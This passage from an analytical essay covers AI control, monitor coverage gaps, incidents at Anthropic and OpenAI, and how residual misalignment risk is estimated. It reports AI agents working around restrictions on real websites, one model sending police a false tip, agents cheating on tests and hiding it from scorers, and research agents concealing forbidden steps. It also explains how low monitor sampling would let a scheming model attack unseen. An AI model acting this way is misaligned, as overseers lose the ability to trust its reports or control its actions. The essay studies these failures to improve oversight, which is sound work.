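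About 50,000 contractors had access to the platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Together they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the people its filters are designed to stop.

Nobody noticed for so long because a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs. Without logs, reviewers could examine the traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. Nobody had much reason to do that, because Anthropic had not considered the platforms a possible source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026.

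After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately asked for harmful material, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

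This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but is weaker evidence about the other 378 from the exercises, because 30 clean transcripts could turn up even if nearly one in ten had a problem. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed, which is harder to check. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

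The Next Web also reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The company said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That conclusion seems right, because a gap that leaves no record is found only if somebody happens to look for it.

Another delayed discovery followed in the autumn. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case from July, covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The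 tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

### Coverage, exceptions and delay

None of these cases shows a model pursuing a secret long-term plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closest, since many tried to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system, but their aim was to pass the test. The contractor platforms involved no misbehaving model.

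Poor design explains only part of what went wrong. OpenAI's isolated environment failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Developers should expect some barriers to fail this way, which is why they add monitors. The monitors might have limited the damage, but they were not running on those tests.

Both companies had made exceptions for an understandable reason. OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure what its models could do without them. Control arguments depend on such measurements, so some of the riskiest work at an AI company will always happen with some safeguards off.

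But the monitors can stay on while a model's abilities are measured. A filter that refuses requests would spoil the measurement, whereas a monitor that only reads and raises alerts would hardly affect it. Anthropic's setting had the same fault, because it removed the logs along with the filters. A sensible rule would grant exceptions from blocking but not from recording, and require more monitoring wherever a filter is off.

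Gaps in a monitor's coverage can easily matter more than its quality. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of attacks by the agents it covers, but covers only 90% of a company's agents. If monitored and unmonitored agents attack equally often, all attacks by unmonitored agents succeed, as do 1% of the rest, for a total of 10.9%. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would lower this only to 10%, while extending the existing monitor to 99% of agents would lower it to about 2%. A scheming model that could recognise the gap could attack only when unmonitored, and the monitor would then stop none of its attacks.

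The cases give less evidence that organisations are unwilling to switch off a system they depend on. OpenAI resumed its tests within days of finding a serious compromise, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone felt pressure to do so. After the breach, the company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, which OpenAI says caused significant costs and delays.

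That pause came after a public incident, when the case for stopping was unusually strong. A company would find it harder to pause a model that does much of its daily work because of an ambiguous alert. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its main products and systems. Taking Claude offline for a week would therefore slow most of the company's engineering, including any needed to investigate the alert.

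### Whether the lapses can be repaired

Defenders of control can reply that these failures are the easiest kind to fix, because turning on a monitor, keeping a log or deciding who may stop a test requires no scientific breakthrough. Both companies have started to make such repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and it has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices.

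Disclosing failures is also progress. Anthropic says it published its lapses partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz was moderately more positive after reading the August risk report, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. It would be a mistake to treat the companies that disclose the most as the least safe, because a developer that never looks for gaps has none to report.

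The reply is convincing about the gaps that the companies have found, but an organisation that keeps changing its systems keeps creating new ones. The average number open is roughly the rate at which new gaps appear multiplied by how long each one lasts. If a company creates four gaps a year, about 3.7 are open on average when each lasts eleven months, and about 0.3 when each lasts one month. Most of the delay in the cases above came before anyone in charge understood the problem, so faster discovery would help much more than faster repair.

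Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, along with a safety review whenever the organisation changes a system. Both could find gaps before an accident reveals them, but organisations tend to neglect such routines when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect improved security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company that fixed every organisational fault would still face the capability gap, but it would learn whether its measures work, which it cannot do while they are switched off.

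Disclosure so far also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic had one of its models review a draft of the August report. The review criticised the removal of every detail of an incident that the model judged to be among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of these reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not asked for one.

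## How developers estimate the risk that remains

Anthropic disclosed its missing filters in its *Risk Report* (2026), whose main purpose is to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place. The 186-page report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. The section on misalignment is the most relevant to control and gives the most detailed reasoning.

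### The accounting

Anthropic tries to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour with its safeguards in place. Expected harm is weighted by probability, so a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster counts as a thousandth of that disaster. The estimate excludes harm from honest mistakes and careless work.

The main calculation covers misalignment that nobody caused on purpose, and divides it into three kinds:

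- **Known:** Anthropic has reason to think it exists, usually because staff have seen it.
- **Unknown and pervasive:** it would appear across a wide range of inputs.
- **Unknown and context-dependent:** it would appear only in situations narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

For each kind, the risk is P × H × U. P is the chance that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it occurs and nothing stops it, and U is the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Adding the three products gives the total. Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers:

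| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Fraction unmitigated (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for P × H together | Low for P × H together | Low |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure its factors. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a measurement. The formula is still useful because the company has to say which factor it thinks is small when using it, and critics can then challenge its reasons.

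### The eight claims

Anthropic supports these ratings with eight claims.

1. **Its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.** These are abilities to undermine, on purpose, the oversight that Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.
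2. **The expected harm from known misalignment is low.** Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but thinks they were trying to do well at the task they had. It concedes that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect.
3. **Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.** Earlier models with similar training showed no sign of it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in obvious ways. Anthropic also thinks that its training probably did not produce such misalignment unnoticed, and that its alignment tests would probably have found it.
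4. **The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low.** The arguments resemble those for pervasive misalignment but are weaker, because rarer misbehaviour leaves less evidence. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.
5. **Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.** A model would probably need several attempts, and the monitors would see some of them. Staff would then notice at least one and respond.
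6. **Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment.** Anthropic relies less on its ability to contain such a model than on the improbability of having one.
7. **The threat modelling is sufficient.** Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and escape from its systems, and argues that they cover the serious possibilities.
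8. **The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.** Anthropic argues that few people have both the skill and the motive.

Only the claims about safeguards are control claims in Redwood's sense. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model is misaligned, which sets P at 100%, so the case depends entirely on U. The closest claim in Anthropic's report concerns pervasive misalignment, and there the company says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work. The report's low overall risk rating therefore depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic's models are not badly misaligned. Anthropic has one of the most developed control programmes in the industry, but it does not claim that control alone would keep a thoroughly misaligned model safe.

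The claim about repeated attempts depends heavily on how much activity the monitors check. According to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If it recognised every harmful attempt it checked, its chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would be 94% among the coding agents (1 − 0.75¹⁰) and 2% in the other traffic (1 − 0.998¹⁰). There, a model would have to make about 350 attempts before the monitor had a 50% chance of catching one. A separate monitor covers more of the traffic, but it checks only what the model wrote, not what the model was responding to.

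### How much depends on covert abilities

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. They would fail because Anthropic repeatedly treats a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that there is none. This reasoning is sound for a model that can't hide misalignment, but if a model can hide it, a clean record from earlier models, good results in alignment tests and a lack of visible scheming are all much less informative.

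The monitoring depends on the same claim. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that a researcher standing in for a misaligned model got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. The monitors therefore work largely because models need to plan in writing.

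Anthropic's case against pervasive misalignment rests on four arguments. Anthropic judges that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". Four moderately good arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But covert abilities could defeat several of them at once, a common-cause failure of the kind that also affects layered safeguards.

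Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Assume that the harm is the same size in every case, so that only P and U matter:

| | Models lack covert abilities | Models have them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe misalignment (P) | 1% | 10% |
| Fraction unmitigated (U) | 10% | 80% |
| P × U | 0.1% | 8% |
| Probability that this column is true | 95% | 5% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.095% | 0.4% |

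The total is about 0.5%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the models have covert abilities. Someone who assumed that the models lack these abilities would report 0.1%.

Averaging each factor separately also gives the wrong answer. The average chance of misalignment is 1.45% and the average unmitigated fraction is 13.5%, which multiply to 0.2%. This is too low because the two factors rise together. If severe misalignment has occurred without anyone noticing, the models are more likely to have covert abilities, so the safeguards are more likely to fail. In this example, the unmitigated fraction among cases where misalignment has occurred is 34%.

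Mowshowitz makes the same objection, without numbers, to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment. He thinks that if a pervasively misaligned model had escaped detection across a wide range of situations, Anthropic would have to be badly wrong about its ability to detect misalignment, and would then be unlikely to stop the harm.

The example also suggests that, at these numbers, a developer should put more effort into gathering evidence about what models can hide than into better monitoring of models that can't hide much. Halving the doubt about covert abilities lowers the total from 0.5% to 0.3%, while halving the unmitigated fraction in the left-hand column lowers it only to 0.45%.

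Among the limitations of its analysis, Anthropic lists the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It also warns that abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Either problem would also weaken its evidence about covert abilities.

### From "very low" to "low"

The August report grew out of a much smaller pilot. To practice for obligations Anthropic might later face, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models it had deployed by summer 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR.

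Anthropic then promised a similar report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy had required a case against misalignment risk only for models that could automate AI research beyond a certain level. Anthropic said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Writing the report whether or not a model had that ability meant that less depended on that judgement.

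In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made three claims: experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, the alignment tests had found none, and the model was unable to undermine those tests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which followed under a new policy of reporting on all deployed models together, began with the same first two claims. By August, the claim of inability had moved from last to first, which better reflects how much depends on it.

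The wording of these documents can matter a lot. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from February's "very low" to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents. It said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but that it had become less certain. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the most serious incident, which came from testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the rating was sensible, because an unexpected event is evidence against a company's understanding of its models, even before anyone knows what went wrong.

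But the incidents may not explain the whole change. In June, before they came to light, Anthropic had described alignment risk as "low" in the documentation for Mythos 5. Either Anthropic had changed its view earlier, or the word meant different things in the two documents.

Mowshowitz also points out that the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so it could not consistently rate the overall risk as "very low", unless the labels cover such wide ranges that comparing them means little. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean towards "medium". In the invented example, including the doubt about covert abilities increases the risk fivefold, but nobody could tell from Anthropic's labels whether that should change the rating.

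### Objections from outside readers

Mowshowitz's most important criticism concerns the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A schemer that behaves well in every test, and badly only when it is confident nobody is testing it, could count as context-dependent. Control is mainly meant for this kind of model, but Anthropic's evidence is weakest for context-dependent misalignment.

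He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. The company had missed real intrusions during cybersecurity tests, and found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search about 141,000 old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a further intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that even this search missed. It happened in January, and Anthropic did not know about it when it rated misalignment risk "very low" in February.

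Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious as the four already known. This is good evidence that the company hasn't overlooked many conspicuous intrusions. It is weaker evidence about subtle sabotage, partly because the search looked for signs of internet access and partly because Claude did the reviewing.

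Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. As mitigating evidence, it reports that its models did not mention these gaps when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. This is reassuring only if the models answered honestly, since a model with covert abilities could choose not to mention a gap it could exploit.

Mowshowitz thinks the list of eight routes to catastrophe has a similar flaw. A company that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown that it can handle dangers it thought of. To learn how well it would handle unexpected ones, it would need to test its general safeguards against dangers it had not considered when designing them. An outside team could list such dangers and keep the list from the safeguards' designers.

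Despite all this, Mowshowitz agrees with several of the main claims for now, including the one about covert abilities, and thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. He became slightly less confident of this as he read, because he had expected Anthropic to have better arguments. Readers who already trusted the company's conclusion should probably become slightly less confident too.

### What METR could check

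GovAI welcomed the risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. METR has reviewed several of the reports, with different levels of access, and reached mixed conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It concluded that this section of February's company-wide report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. METR kept this assessment in an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

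METR had much less information when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't run their own tests of covert abilities, and most of the uncertainty is about those abilities.

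METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the published August report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up but judged it to be below that threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the internal version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

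In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and it criticizes the August report for understating the acceleration. METR's estimate of the acceleration for October was also about two, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, so the public statement was more confident than the evidence allowed.

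Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, since faster competitors would add to the risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

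Anthropic responds that the threshold, a doubling, is an early warning rather than the danger itself. The company worries most about self-reinforcing progress that leads to a thousandfold improvement, or far more, in a single year. This explains how METR could agree that the risk was low and still object to the wording. But an early warning is of little use if the company waits until it is certain before announcing it.

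Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's policy counts both observed and expected acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

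METR's review appeared 113 days after the date the August report covered. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time, so a "low" rating for the July models is limited evidence about the models the company was using when METR confirmed the rating.

### Comparing companies

METR (2025) also set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into an overview of the industry. The first attempt, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

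METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. Its main finding, according to the summary *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. They could not have made it highly robust, so a company that looked for it would have had a good chance of shutting it down.

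This finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same period, because a small rogue deployment that staff soon shut down is not a catastrophe. But it shows how much the rating depended on the agents' inability to make a breach last. METR's report did not cover indirect ways of undermining safety, such as subtly sabotaging safety research. Anthropic's estimate includes such sabotage, so the report cannot confirm that part of it.

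OpenAI rates what a model can do, for instance as "High" or "Critical" in cyber ability, and describes the safeguards it has added. Google DeepMind's safety framework similarly links safeguards to levels of ability, and the company's June 2026 plan describes defences against its own agents.

OpenAI has also given outsiders some of the information they need to judge its tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that OpenAI completed for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and monitoring results were not misleading. METR later assessed the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release.

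An ability rating is easier to test than Anthropic's estimate, because evaluators can observe a model completing a task but cannot observe the probability that it has a hidden disposition. But the rating gives little information about P or U. A "Critical" model with excellent safeguards may pose less residual risk than a "High" model that nobody monitors, so readers cannot rank the companies by comparing one's ability ratings with another's risk ratings.

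## Research that nobody can check

Anthropic's estimate of residual risk leaves out harm from honest mistakes and careless work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks these account for much of the danger from AI. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, published in January 2025, he argues that a company could keep its early AI under control, use it for safety research, and still cause a catastrophe by trusting the results.

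### Wentworth's argument

In Wentworth's simplified history, companies first build early transformative AI and later superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves several hard technical problems, and he thinks nobody currently knows how. He says many researchers put the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for early schemers, but thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence, which the range leaves out.

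On this view, early AI matters mainly because companies hope it will solve the problems of superintelligence for them. If an early AI's alignment research is wrong, it has failed at its main job, even if it never attacks anyone.

The research can be wrong even if no AI is scheming. Wentworth uses "slop" for work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. Slop is hard to catch in this field because testing an idea on a superintelligence risks the disaster that the idea is supposed to prevent. In the scenario he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks its AI for a solution, gets a plausible one and believes it. The company then lets its AI improve itself, and nobody sees the mistake until it is too late.

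He describes several variations. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get reassuring answers with fatal gaps, because finding arguments that convince a few particular people is easier than solving the problem. Or researchers may examine the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and wrongly take this as a reason to trust its research.

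Control measures can stop an AI from sabotaging research, but they do little to improve the work of an AI that isn't trying to sabotage it. Ruling out sabotage therefore doesn't show that the research is good.

Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence does not help, because each generation of AI must then both be safe and get the next generation to do good alignment research.

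One reader objected that some of these failures come from bad leadership, such as managers who want alignment research only for show, and that the others would ruin any safety research. Wentworth conceded that other safety research shares the problem to some extent, but he thinks deep technical understanding makes it easier for managers, officials and average researchers to get things right, as it has in electrical engineering. His argument therefore also counts against much of the alignment work that companies do on today's models.

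### Putting numbers on the two stages

Another reader turned the argument into a small numerical model. It assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, so humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5%, the chance of survival rises to 0.95%. If the same money is spent on alignment and cuts the later risk to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%.

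The reader concluded that both were excellent uses of money. With eight billion people alive, the 0.05 percentage points from control would save four million lives in expectation, at $250 each. But the same money gains 18 times as much when spent on alignment, and even perfect control could raise survival only to 1%. These numbers therefore support Wentworth on where the next billion dollars should go.

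The model assumes that spending a billion dollars on a stage roughly doubles the odds of surviving it. For superintelligence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:98. If the odds exactly double at a stage with risk p, the chance of surviving it is multiplied by 2/(2 − p). This factor is nearly 2 when p is close to 100% and nearly 1 when p is small, so the money does the most good at the riskier stage.

With the early risk fixed at 10%, the comparison depends on the risk from superintelligence:

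| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra spending | Survival if control doubles the early odds | Survival if alignment doubles the later odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.4% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.0% | 87.7% |

At a 5% risk, control gains about twice as much as alignment. People who think superintelligence will probably go well therefore have reason to prefer control, while those as pessimistic as Wentworth should put their money elsewhere. At a 99% risk, roughly the first ten billion dollars should go to alignment before any goes to control, since it takes almost ten doublings to raise the odds of a good outcome from 1 to 99 to the 9 to 1 of early AI.

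Control could also take fewer resources than alignment, as its advocates believe. This would matter a great deal in the lower rows of the table but not in the top row, where even eliminating the early risk would gain only 0.1 percentage points.

The model's weakest assumption is that the two stages are independent. If controlling early AI also improves alignment research enough to lower the later risk from 99% to 98%, control alone raises the chance of survival to 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%, which is higher than the model's estimate for spending on alignment. Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and defenders of control is about whether control would have this effect.

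### What the two sides disagree about

Shlegeris found Wentworth's argument "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early schemers reduces risk under many assumptions, and that it is up to sceptics to show otherwise. He has not justified a precise share, because doing so would require forecasting how AI development will unfold. For example, a scheming AI that escaped might force developers to build a superintelligence they couldn't control.

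He also thinks slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it were scheming. Reviewers would then have to look for deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. Wentworth replies that early AIs probably won't scheme enough, or well enough, for this to be the main problem.

Shlegeris and Wentworth discussed an AI that sometimes gives a false answer to a hard numerical question. Shlegeris thought that asking twice in different words, and asking for the reasoning, would make it hard for the AI to lie consistently. Wentworth replied that the most likely false answer comes from a mistake people naturally make, or is one that most experts wrongly believe. An AI could give that answer every time, perhaps because its training rewarded it for agreeing with the experts, so checking for consistency is much better at catching invented answers than common mistakes.

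About eight months after the first exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified a crux of their disagreement. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. By Wentworth's account, neither had yet argued the point in any depth.

Wentworth has given some of his reasons. He thinks the AIs that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as able as the best human scientists, and that reading an AI's written reasoning may still be enough to catch schemers. AIs may also not scheme by default, or their schemes may fail because they do not fully cooperate with one another. He also thinks the future may be too strange for any of these scenarios to fit.

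The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens the point about cooperation, because many OpenAI agents worked together on it. However, they were only trying to pass a test.

### Which research people can check

The premise that bad alignment research will go unnoticed depends on how people would check it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by the way people judge it:

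| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the number went up | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Ordinary science, including mathematics | Experiments, predictions and proofs | Testing whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Judging an overall safety strategy before anyone can test it |

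Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science but a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. Some alignment research is conceptual, and he worries most about AI-produced work of that kind.

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether the author was brilliant, careless or scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that have written convincing but false proofs. A sound checker would reject such a proof even if it convinced a human reader.

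Wentworth expects AIs to make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields while still producing slop in alignment, partly because training can reward an AI for playing to its human judges' biases. If he is right, an AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that its alignment research is good.

One of Wentworth's readers hoped to avoid the problem by having AI formally prove that a safety method works. But a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Engineers can write a theorem stating that a small program never reads a certain file, but nobody knows how to write one stating that a large neural network will treat people well. Deciding whether a proposed theorem captures that idea would itself be conceptual research.

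Carlsmith proposes to start with research that experiments can check, have AIs do a huge amount of it, and use the results to find better ways of judging research that experiments can't check. For instance, a company could keep recent discoveries in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the AI to reproduce them. If the physicists succeeded, people might also be able to get reliable answers from AI in fields where they can't judge them directly.

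Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, without relying on major advances that people can judge only by argument. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging AI work in general. But a bug in ordinary AI research may only waste a training run, whereas a flaw in the case for deploying a dangerous model could be catastrophic. Carlsmith also accepts that combining many experimental results into a judgement about safety is partly conceptual.

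Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think nearly all alignment research involves such judgements. An AI that designs a safety test has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Whoever makes the final assessment also has to decide how far results from today's models apply to a more capable one.

In science, later work usually corrects poor judgement. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments helped change their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

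They also show how sound papers can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a company thinks its next model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the papers would have looked the same whether it was true or false. If the assumption is false, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the overall chance is about 5%. This is the same common-cause failure that affects layered safeguards, and it may be worse when copies of one AI model write all the papers.

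### What AI researchers have achieved

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on alignment problems with measurable answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. This setup stands in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model performs as well as it can.

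Two human researchers spent seven days refining the most promising existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97. On tasks the AIs had not seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The best method scored nearly perfectly in the experiment, but when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suspects this reflects the limits of an early trial, which tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. Anthropic could discover the difference between the two results because the second test was safe to run, but a company with a method for aligning superintelligence might not be able to test it safely.

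Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success. They asked teams of AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The AI researchers knew which test scores they had to improve but never saw the questions, and a further test was hidden from them entirely.

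The best-scoring methods beat the untrained models on the hidden test for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In the seven areas where human experts had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one after about six hours on average. Giving the AIs a human's idea to start from did not improve their results.

The humans and the AI did not compete on equal terms. The 28 experts had up to eight hours each to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the tests and AIs search for methods.

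This is good evidence that AI can produce more than slop in alignment research. It is much weaker evidence against Wentworth's main concern, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with good tests, and the problems of superintelligence lack such tests.

Some of the AIs doing the research also cheated. Monitoring caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating they detected. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, one AI noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

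### Work that looks better than it is

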